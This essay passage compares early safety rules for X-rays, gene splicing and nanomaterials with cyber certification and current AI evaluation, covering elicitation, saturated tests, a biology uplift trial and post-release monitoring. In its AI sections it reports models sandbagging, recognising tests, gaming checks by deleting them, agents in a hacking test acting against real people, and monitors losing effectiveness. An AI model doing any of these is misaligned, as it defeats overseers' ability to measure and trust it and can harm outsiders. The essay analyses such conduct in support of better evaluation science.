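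Claims are a better measure than confidence, because a claim means someone has lost money. But careful companies may be more likely to get a certificate. Suppose certification has no effect, and each year 0.5 percent of careful companies and 5 percent of careless ones make a claim. If 95 percent of certified companies are careful but only 20 percent of the others are, certified companies will have a claim rate 82 percent lower than the others. Selection would have to be that strong to explain the whole gap, so the scheme may well do some good. There is evidence of some selection, though. Certified organisations told Pye Tait Consulting that they would very probably have adopted the controls anyway, and one manufacturer found it already met about 90 percent of them.

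This is the reverse of the adverse selection that King and Lenox suspected in the chemical industry, and it makes the scheme look more effective than it is, rather than useless. The government could separate the two effects by offering free certification to a random half of a group of applicants and comparing the two halves' insurance claims over several years. National attack figures can't separate them because fewer than 1 percent of eligible organisations had a certificate, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

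### AI-assisted attacks and known good practice

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. The agency found that the attackers were faster, cheaper and more persistent but were not exploiting new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

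This supports means-based rules that build on known good practice. Investigators have traced many break-ins to causes such as a forgotten password or an unpatched server, so we know these let intruders in even without a measure of overall security. Reports of reactor shutdowns gave INPO's inspectors the same kind of evidence.

However, the finding covers only the attacks the NCSC had seen. The agency described the current AI tools as noisy and easy to detect, and warned that later ones might be quieter. It is also easier to identify the practice that would have stopped an attack after the attack has happened. And a company can know good practice but fail to follow it everywhere, which is a reason to spend more on checking how companies apply their precautions than on adding new ones.

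Good practice can also go out of date quickly. Cyber Essentials gives companies 14 days to install updates for serious flaws, which it identifies partly by a severity score of 7 or more. On 1 December, a week after its reassuring finding, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC now wanted organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. The number of patches is growing too. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) quotes the agency's head as saying that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. A company that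 takes the full 14 days can still pass its Cyber Essentials assessment, and the scheme reviews its controls only once a year.

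## What happened with X-rays, gene splicing and nanomaterials before their hazards could be measured?

After decades of work, cybersecurity still has no unit of security. X-ray users had no agreed unit of radiation for more than thirty years. Once they had one, their rules changed as their measurements improved. Biologists who splice genes and companies that make nanomaterials also adopted safety rules before they could measure the hazard, with quite different results.

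### X-rays and reddened skin

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and within months people who worked with them had skin burns and hair loss. Operators often held a hand in the beam to check that the tube was working. *Historical view of the effects of radiation on cancer cells* dates the first report of skin cancer caused by X-rays to 1902. The patient was a technician who regularly tested tubes this way.

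*Early X-ray workers* (Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues, 2015) estimated the risk of dying from radiation using a book of honour with biographies of 404 victims, obituaries, and the membership lists of radiological societies. People who began using X-rays in 1896 had up to a 10 to 25 percent chance of eventually dying from radiation. For those who began in the early 1900s, when the United States had only 300 to 600 medical users, the risk was 1 to 2 percent. These rough figures suggest that the risk fell steeply before anyone had set a dose limit. Better equipment probably explains part of the fall. Operators also had an obvious reason to be careful, because X-rays burned their hands.

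Doctors measured X-ray doses by their effect on skin, using the "erythema dose", the amount of radiation that turned skin red. It was a poor unit, because people's skin differs, the redness takes days to appear, and a dose spread over a week reddens skin less than the same dose in an hour. Penetrating rays can also do a lot of damage inside the body while causing little reddening. The European Environment Agency describes a more repeatable test used by William Rollins, a Boston dentist. He put a photographic plate outside the casing of the X-ray tube and considered the shielding adequate if the plate did not fog in seven minutes. Any doctor could copy this test, but Rollins had no evidence that seven minutes was the right threshold.

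In March 1921 Ironside Bruce, a well-known London radiologist, died of a blood disease that colleagues blamed on his work. Two months later British radiologists, physicists and pathologists formed a committee on protection. According to *X-Ray and Radium Protection Committee* (1921), a notice of its first meeting, the committee planned to issue advice very soon, collect data on the effects of radiation and do research if necessary. One member came from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national institute for measurement.

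The committee's advice, published that summer, recommended lead screens, good ventilation, a working day of no more than seven hours, and long holidays, preferably outdoors. It set no dose limit, and a hospital could follow these means-based rules without measuring radiation. The committee had no legal power to enforce them.

Epidemiologists later found that British radiologists who entered the field before 1921 died of cancer at a rate about 75 percent higher than that of other doctors, while those who entered later had about the same rate overall. The committee's precautions in the 1920s probably removed much of the danger, but X-ray machines were also improving. Some danger remained that nobody could have seen at the time. After forty years, an excess of cancer appeared among radiologists who had started between 1921 and 1954.

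### From the roentgen to today's dose limits

In 1928 an international commission adopted the roentgen as a unit of radiation. X-rays ionise air by knocking electrons out of its molecules, and an instrument can collect the resulting electric charge between two metal plates. *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* defines one roentgen as the amount of radiation that produces a certain amount of this ionisation in a given volume of air at standard temperature and pressure. Air is a more consistent reference than skin, which varies from person to person.

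Two laboratories can use the same definition of a unit and still get different readings. Lauriston Taylor, a physicist at the US National Bureau of Standards, took a portable instrument to Europe in 1931 and found that the national laboratories agreed to within about one percent. *Lauriston Taylor*, a biographical article, quotes a colleague who thought nobody had done more to make a roentgen in Washington the same as one in London or Paris.

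The first limits still came from reddened skin. In 1925 Arthur Mutscheller, a physicist in New York, estimated how much radiation reached the operators at several well-run X-ray installations. They seemed healthy, so he proposed a "tolerance dose" of a hundredth of an erythema dose per month. Once physicists had put the erythema dose at about 600 roentgens, the conversion was easy:

600 ÷ 100 = 6 roentgens a month, or 0.2 a day.

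The international protection committee adopted a limit of 0.2 roentgens a day in 1934. The figure was based on the apparent good health of a few people over a few years, which could not rule out cancers that take decades to develop. According to ATOMICA, a Japanese encyclopedia of nuclear energy, the international limit then stayed the same for 16 years. The American committee halved its own limit in 1936, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, applied the lower figure to its workers.

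The later limits are easier to compare in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that adjusts for how much biological damage each type of radiation does. For X-rays, one roentgen is roughly 10 mSv.

| Year | Limit for workers | Approximate mSv a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 0.2 roentgens a day | 600 |
| 1936 (US only) | 0.1 roentgens a day | 300 |
| 1950 | 0.3 roentgens a week | 150 |
| Late 1950s | 5 rem a year (an older unit) | 50 |
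| 1990 | 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years | 20 |

The committees lowered the limits as they learned more about harm. Scientists did not begin to quantify the risks to people until half a century after Röntgen's discovery (Doll, 1995, *Hazards of ionising radiation*). Much of the evidence came from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan, whom researchers have followed for decades. This evidence undermined the idea of a tolerance dose, because the risk of cancer seemed to rise with dose and nobody could find a level that was clearly harmless. American advisers replaced the term with "maximum permissible dose" in 1954. The international committee, now called the ICRP, lists the 1990 limits in its timeline as the ones still in use. Many governments have written the committee's figures into law, though it remains an advisory body.

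### Epistemic iteration

The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this kind of progress "epistemic iteration". As The HPS Podcast explains, people begin an inquiry from an imperfect starting point, then use the results to correct that starting point. Chang's main example is temperature. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo asks what people had to settle before they could measure it.

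Checking that mercury expands evenly as it warms seems to require a thermometer that already works, so the problem was circular. People started with touch, built instruments that agreed with touch in obvious cases, and then trusted the instruments when the two disagreed. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers with others of the same type. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, but air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed closely. Regnault therefore preferred air thermometers, and he improved temperature measurement this way without knowing the true temperature of anything.

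The X-ray committees used reddened skin as a crude measure of dose and based a crude limit on it, which gave hospitals a reason to monitor their staff. The roentgen then replaced reddening as the measure, and cancer studies showed that doses too small to redden skin could still do harm.

The process can stall at any stage. Careless X-ray operators learned from their burns within days, but the tolerance dose took decades to correct, partly because few people were counting cancers. A rough first measure therefore justifies starting with rough rules only if someone keeps collecting evidence and can change the rules in response.

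### Gene splicing before and after Asilomar

Gene splicing, also called recombinant DNA research, joins DNA from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy it. In the early 1970s, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

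Nobody had fallen ill from gene splicing, so biologists had no evidence of harm like the burned hands of X-ray operators. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would splice in DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. A pause like this needs much less measurement than a limit, because scientists only have to know which experiments a laboratory is doing, not how dangerous they are.

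About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the work could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. It described four levels of containment, for minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and advised against a few experiments altogether, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Researchers were to combine physical barriers, such as hoods and sealed rooms, with biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

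The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set levels of physical containment from P1, an ordinary tidy laboratory, to P4, a laboratory with airlocks and sealed cabinets. Today's biosafety levels are similar, and some AI companies have imitated them in their safety frameworks.

The containment levels in the gene-splicing guidelines relied on guesses about risk. For example, no one had measured the risk from monkey DNA or frog DNA, but the guidelines required stricter containment for monkey DNA, on the theory that a virus hidden in it was more likely to infect people.

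Researchers could, however, measure the containment. A strain qualified for the middle grade of biological containment only if no more than one in 100 million of its bacteria could maintain the spliced DNA outside special laboratory conditions. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, developed a strain that bile would kill and that needed nutrients not found in the gut. The containment test didn't show what the bacteria would do to a person if they escaped.

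British officials tried to estimate more of the chain. Under a scheme they adopted in the late 1970s, a laboratory multiplied three factors:

risk score = access × expression × damage.

Access was the chance that the bacteria would get into someone and survive, expression was the chance that the foreign gene would work there, and damage was the chance that the gene's product would cause harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory put access at one in a thousand, expression at one in a million and damage at one. Multiplying these would give a score of one in a billion. Experts had to guess many of the inputs, so the score was better for ranking experiments than for predicting illness. But scientists could use it to find which guess mattered most and then test that guess.

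#### Why the rules became looser

By 1977 biologists had two reasons to be less worried about gene splicing. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever DNA it received. Other scientists discovered that animal genes contain long interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria would usually fail to make a working protein from DNA taken directly from animals.

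NIH scientists also ran a direct test in a high-containment laboratory. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli*, and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. Bacteria with a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. Some other preparations, with linked copies, did infect mice when injected. Most biologists found the results reassuring, but critics objected that the results came from one virus and one laboratory strain.

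NIH relaxed its guidelines on gene splicing in stages from 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Evidence had led to looser rules here but stricter limits on X-rays. Both changes fit Chang's account, in which iteration is meant to correct the first guess, whether it was too lax or too strict.

Some historians find the evidence less convincing and put more emphasis on how much scientists and new biotechnology companies wanted to get on with the work. Several people who had attended the Falmouth meeting complained at the time that its published summary was more reassuring than the discussion. They had agreed that the weakened strain would not cause an epidemic, but not that it could never pass its new DNA to a tougher strain. Still, gene splicing has since become routine in laboratories worldwide, and nobody has reported the kind of epidemic Berg's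 critics feared.

A broader criticism is that the scientists defined the problem too narrowly. Asilomar's organisers concentrated on laboratory accidents and left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Berg and colleagues did warn that large-scale use of gene splicing in industry, medicine and agriculture might later cause serious problems, but the containment levels did little to address them. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and to lift it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some of the research at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had reviewed it.

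Leaving out weapons mattered because the Soviet Union was secretly starting a programme during the same years to make them with the new methods. The polyoma experiment could not have revealed this danger, because it tested what happens when bacteria escape by accident. Scientists who choose a narrow hazard may be able to measure it sooner, but a reassuring result is not evidence that the hazards they left out are small.

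### Nanomaterials and the choice of a quantity

A nanomaterial has at least one dimension between about 1 and 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The smallest particles often behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. This difference makes them useful in sunscreens, coatings and batteries, but it also means that safety tests on the ordinary substance may not apply to them.

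Toxicologists usually express a dose as a mass, but mass can be a poor guide here. For round particles with diameter d and density ρ, a mass m has

total surface area = 6m ÷ (ρd)

number of particles = 6m ÷ (πρd³).

Halving the diameter therefore doubles the surface and multiplies the number of particles by eight. For one milligram of a material with a density of 4 grams per cubic centimetre:

| Diameter | Number of particles | Total surface |
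|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nanometres | 480 million | 15 cm² |
| 100 nanometres | 480 billion | 150 cm² |
| 20 nanometres | 60 trillion | 750 cm² |

An exposure limit in milligrams would treat titanium dioxide, carbon nanotubes and silver particles alike. When rats breathed titanium dioxide, a white pigment, particles of about 20 nanometres caused much more inflammation than the same mass of particles of about 250 nanometres. The difference largely disappeared when researchers plotted inflammation against surface area, so surface area is a good candidate for measuring doses of that pigment, but not of every nanomaterial. Carbon nanotubes are long and thin like asbestos fibres, so their length and number may matter more, and silver particles do some of their damage by dissolving.

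Exposure was also hard to measure, because ordinary city air contains thousands of tiny particles per cubic centimetre from traffic and cooking, and a simple counter can't tell them from the ones a factory has made. In a 2010 draft, a US government institute proposed a workplace limit for carbon nanotubes of seven micrograms per cubic metre of air. After its measurement method improved, it recommended a limit of one microgram in 2013. That was about the lowest amount the method could measure reliably, though the institute estimated that some risk would remain.

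### A framework that could stop a project

The chemical company DuPont and Environmental Defense, an American campaign group, began working together on nanomaterials in 2005. According to Goode's *Framing the DuPont/ED Nano Risk Framework*, they released a draft of their risk framework for public comment in February 2007 and the final version that June. A company using the framework describes the material, follows it from manufacture to disposal, assesses the risks, decides what to do, and reviews the decision when new data arrive. Where it lacks data, it should assume something reasonably close to the worst case.

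This management-based rule did not require an agreed unit of measurement, and it seems to have affected at least one decision. Instrument Business Outlook's *Nanotechnology* reports that DuPont applied the framework to iron particles for cleaning up polluted ground, found that it knew too little about some of the risks, and postponed testing until it had more data. But DuPont had chosen the rule, the project and the standard of evidence itself. A less careful competitor could ignore the framework, and a coalition of trade unions and environmental groups rejected it largely because it was voluntary.

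### The voluntary reporting schemes

Governments wanted to know which nanomaterials companies were making and what safety data they had. When Defra, the British environment department, consulted on a voluntary reporting scheme, it acknowledged that there was very little evidence from which to judge the risks (Defra 2006). It launched the scheme in September 2006. Defra mainly asked companies for information they already had, whereas the methane partnership asks its members to measure their emissions.

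The UK Government (2009) reported only 13 submissions. A royal commission on pollution had recommended compulsory reporting. Ministers replied that they were considering a revised scheme, and would look again at compulsion if they tried a voluntary scheme first and industry did not respond.

The American scheme did only slightly better. The EPA launched it in January 2008 after contacting more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. By December, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 29 companies and associations had reported 123 materials. Many of these existed only for research, and very few submissions included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment. Only four companies had joined the part that involved new tests.

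The EPA estimated that about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale had not been reported. The estimate is rough because it relied on a supplier database and a list of consumer products whose compilers had not verified their contents. The agency still judged that the scheme "can be considered successful", since it had learned things it would not otherwise have learned in a year. It had also discovered several companies that should have filed legally required notices for their carbon nanotubes and similar materials. But it concluded in the same report that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily. The Environmental Defense Fund was blunter in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), even though it had written a voluntary framework with DuPont.

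Companies had little to gain from reporting and faced no penalty for staying silent, while a report could reveal trade secrets or draw attention to a hazard. Existing law also left a large gap. American companies had to notify the EPA of new chemicals, and the agency had received more than fifty such notices for nanomaterials since 2005. But the law treated particles of an existing chemical as the same substance whatever their size, so a new nanoscale form of titanium dioxide required no notice. European law required registration only above one tonne a year, a threshold better suited to ordinary chemicals than to particles with fifty times the surface area.

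France made reporting compulsory in 2013 for anyone handling more than 100 grams a year, and received over 3,000 declarations in the first year. The French total is not directly comparable with the British 13, because distributors and professional users had to report as well as makers, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. The French could not measure the harm any better than the British, so the lack of a measure can't be the main reason the British scheme failed. The United States introduced a compulsory reporting rule in 2017.

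### Why the three fields fared differently

| | X-rays | Gene splicing | Nanomaterials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faced the harm | Operators and patients | Laboratory staff, then possibly the public | Workers, consumers and wildlife |
| Who took part | Hundreds of doctors at first, later many thousands | A small research community at first | Many companies in many industries |
| Who controlled the money | Hospitals and doctors | In the US, largely NIH | Companies and investors |
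| Could people contain it? | Yes, with lead, distance and shorter hours | Yes, with sealed rooms and weak bacteria | In a factory, but rarely after sale |
| Who worked on the measure | National laboratories and an international commission | NIH and other scientists, who tested particular fears | National laboratories and international bodies |

The X-ray field could make progress without a small membership because the injuries were visible and the people who wrote the rules were often at risk themselves. When Britain reviewed its nanomaterials scheme in 2009, nobody had traced any harm to the materials. The first victim of a harmful particle might not appear for decades, and would probably not be an executive of the company that sold it.

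Biologists had no injuries to learn from either, but NIH could withhold grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH took away some of his funding. Private companies didn't face this pressure and could choose whether to follow the guidelines. Containment also gave biologists time to study a dangerous organism without releasing it. DuPont could contain its iron particles while they were still a project, but no company can recover the particles from paint it has already sold.

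Giving somebody the job of building the measure also mattered, but it was not enough. By 2009 the National Physical Laboratory ran the world's first accredited calibration service for counting airborne nanoparticles. The service helped laboratories get the same count, but it did not show whether the count predicted harm. In the five years to 2007 the British government had spent £10 million on nanoscale measurement and only £3 million on toxicity and other effects on health and the environment. The OECD organised tests of 14 widely used nanomaterials to help supply the missing safety data, with governments and companies sharing the work. The tests could go ahead without every manufacturer volunteering its data, but regulators still needed to know who was making other nanomaterials.

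## How well can the hazards of AI be measured?

Researchers cannot measure a dangerous ability in an AI model directly, the way a laboratory can weigh a nanomaterial, so they give the model tasks and infer from the results what else it might do. They look for ways people could misuse a model, for instance to make a biological weapon or break into computers, and for signs that a model may itself act against its operators' wishes. Misuse is easier to study because researchers can compare how much people can accomplish with and without the model's help.

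### Detecting a dangerous ability

Most biology tests for AI resemble exams. Two well-known ones, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, contain questions written by experts about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment fails. By 2025 the best large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, were outscoring experts on tests like these. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 models by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), the institute found that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology.

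Cyber ability is easier to observe. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text, so there is little doubt about whether it succeeded. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected organisations, did well on such tasks. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag exercises and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

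It is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability. A test records what the model did with one set of instructions, tools and computing time. Let S be the score on that test and B the best score anyone could get out of the same model. Leaving luck aside,

S ≤ B.

If a model scores above a danger threshold in a test, it has crossed the threshold, but a lower score doesn't rule out that it could do so with different prompts or tools. Toxicologists have a similar problem when none of the ten rats in a test falls ill, but they can calculate how large the undetected risk might be. AI testers can't, because they have no way to randomly sample all the prompts and tools that people will ever try.

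Testers try to close the gap between S and B through elicitation, which means rewording the instructions, giving the model more time to reason, connecting it to useful software or switching off its safeguards. Scores usually rise, but testers can't know when they have reached the highest score the model is capable of, and a model that looked harmless in March may do better in June with newer tools. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that some models have scored below their real ability in experiments, which researchers call sandbagging.

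So AI tests can detect a dangerous ability that a model displays, but a poor score is weak evidence of safety.

### Choosing a quantity

Most tests report the percentage of tasks that a model completes. That number depends heavily on the rules of the test. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in k attempts is

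1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 10 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt and needs only one success, it scores 10 percent with one attempt, 57 percent with eight and 81 percent with sixteen. Testers use all three limits. One attempt may be right for judging a customer-service assistant, but an attacker can usually try more than once.

The highest achievable score on a test can be uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, used a test that asked models to exploit 898 real software flaws. The test's developers estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws could be exploited in the required way, so Epoch AI treated 65 percent as a perfect score. On that assumption, a model that exploited 292 flaws would score 50 percent instead of 33 percent.

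Tests also saturate, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Some people concluded that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because they compared the two on nearly saturated tests. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, including newer and harder ones, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

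"Months ahead of trend" is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure danger, because nobody knows how much damage an extra month of progress allows. AI evaluation therefore has many numbers but no agreed unit, and the meaning of a given number changes as test builders replace saturated tests.

### Getting the same result twice

Small differences in set-up can change the result of an AI test, even though a laboratory can run the same questions on the same model a thousand times without the recovery period that carbon monoxide alarms needed. The same model may perform worse when another company hosts it, for example because that company has compressed it to save money. Answers vary between runs even at settings meant to remove randomness. Many testers also use a second AI model to mark the answers, and that model can make mistakes.

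Even a model's name may not identify which version was tested. Mythos Preview had two versions. The early one was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and the one Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. People who disagreed about Mythos Preview were sometimes citing tests of different versions.

Governments have begun to standardise AI testing. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which started in November 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes and later changed its name. In July 2026 it published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside testers. The network recommends that testers state in advance what they want to measure, run each question several times, report the uncertainty, keep full records and check an AI marker against human ones. It also recommends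 dividing the questions into separate sets. A tester might use 70 to 80 percent of them to find the best prompts and settings, then use the rest only once, for the final score. Tuning the prompts on the same questions used for the final score will probably exaggerate what the model can do.

The guide builds on AI 800-2, guidance on automated tests from NIST, the American standards institute that produced the Cybersecurity Framework. The network cites an initial public draft and follows three of its design principles: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. NIST has also published work on how models cheat in tests. Companies may ignore all of this advice.

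AI evaluation has made its clearest progress on repeatability, but it still has nothing like the standard gas that Brookman used to check alarms. To find out whether a hosting company has supplied a degraded model, the network suggests comparing a few trial results with the developer's own scores or other published ones. This is sensible when nothing better exists, but outsiders may then be calibrating their tests against the figures they are supposed to check.

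### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model that scores well on exams is dangerous only if it helps someone do harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of the link between scores and harm in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous requests.

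The participants came in for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had safety training, an introduction to using LLMs and a fully equipped laboratory, but no teacher or written instructions. Their five tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

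The trial could not rule out that the models helped. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes the effect that a panel of experts and skilled forecasters expected before the trial, when they predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without, a ratio of 2.25. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this trial had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

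Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks in one model, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

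The records also show that the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

The trial is good evidence that exam scores in 2025 overstated how much a model could help a beginner in a laboratory. It is less clear how its result relates to an actual attack. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would have made success harder. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask a friend for help. A trial of novices also can't show how much the same models would help a trained biologist, who is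 better placed to spot a wrong answer.

#### Why the result went out of date

The participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. They had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and to Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. Almost eight months passed between the first session and publication, and by June 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.

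If wrong DNA sequences were the main obstacle, a later, more accurate model might remove it, and success rates could rise suddenly rather than gradually. Hong and colleagues point to newer systems for biologists that make fewer of these errors. Users are also getting better at asking for help, and software can now do some laboratory work. For these reasons, the researchers caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that advanced AI could do.

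Bengio and colleagues report rapid progress in another field, programming. In early 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Laboratory trials have a stronger link to harm than exams do, but they take months, while an exam takes hours to run on a new model. Trial results therefore tend to describe models that people have already replaced, while companies have to decide about new ones. In 2025, several companies added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would give meaningful help to novices.

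### Hacking skill and practical harm

A cyberattack happens on computers, so a test of one can be much more realistic than a biology exam, but it still leaves out a lot. The networks that Mythos Preview attacked in testing, for example, were simulated and had known weaknesses. According to the journalist Tom Quinn, UK AISI could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

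Epoch AI distinguished between discovering a flaw in software and developing an exploit, which is a way to use that flaw. An attacker has to do both. The evidence of a jump in exploit development was strong because the jump appeared in many tests and in Anthropic's own trials on real software.

The evidence on how well the model finds flaws was harder to interpret. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could secure their own code. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record rose to 2.4 times the 2025 level in April 2026 and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use, and a company that suddenly searches much more for flaws will find more of them with almost any competent tool. The data-transfer tool curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and several AI scanners had already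 examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

The cleanest test would give an older and a newer model the same code and the same budget, then count the real flaws each one found. The best models already scored near the maximum on every public test of finding flaws that Epoch AI knew of. Epoch AI concluded that the newer model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. This can matter a great deal, because someone has to check every alarm.

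Even a perfect count of the software flaws a model can find would not measure harm. The same discovery can help a criminal break in or help the owner fix the program first, so the damage depends on who gets the model and how quickly people install updates. In cybersecurity, the link to harm is mostly inferred from the model's skill. Biology has at least one large experiment on human performance, but it didn't measure harm either.

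### Why test results may not hold in real use

Some models can tell when they are being tested. A language model may learn to distinguish a test from ordinary work without anyone intending it, whereas a car maker had to program its defeat device. Test questions can be unusually tidy, or the files on a simulated computer may look fake. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real ones more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

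Researchers sometimes learn that a model has recognized a test because it mentions in its written reasoning that it seems to be in one. The network's guide points out that a model that doesn't mention it may still have noticed. Reordering the test, as California's regulators did with Volkswagen, may not help. Testers can change the wording and the setting, but they don't know which clue the model uses to recognize the test.

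Two other problems push scores up instead of down. A model may have seen the questions during training, or it may find a loophole, such as looking up the answers online or deleting the check it was failing. Private questions help with the first problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used a computer simulation of companies, testers and customers. It found that private tests brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction in most cases but widened the gap in a few. The paper offers this as a hypothesis because the result comes from a simulation.

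Tests can also miss problems that appear only in conversation. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests barely changed.

Making a test of a dangerous ability more realistic can make the test itself dangerous. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which the institute gave AI agents internet access, as a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people outside the exercise. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and by October it could resume most of its work. The new controls were necessary,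 but restricting internet access also made the tests slightly less realistic.

#### Watching models after release

If tests before release are unreliable, a company can try to monitor its models in use. Typically a second AI model reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and blocks anything that looks harmful. On 2 December 2026 UK AISI reported that this is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used the institute's tests of new models to track the properties that allow a monitor to catch a misbehaving agent. Many of those properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

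Weaker oversight also makes hazards harder to measure. Regulators learned about diesel cars' emissions by measuring them on the road, and drug regulators learn about rare side effects from patients' reports. If monitors miss more of what AI agents do, developers lose the data they need to check whether their tests predicted it. Checking test results against real use is the least developed of the five steps for AI, and it may be getting worse.

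### What a measurement science would add

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI testing should adopt three practices from older fields such as car safety and medicine: measuring what matters in real use, refining the measures over time, and building institutions with the money and authority to do both. It cites a review of work up to December 2023, which found that fewer than 6 percent of evaluations considered how people interact with the AI and fewer than 10 percent considered the wider setting.

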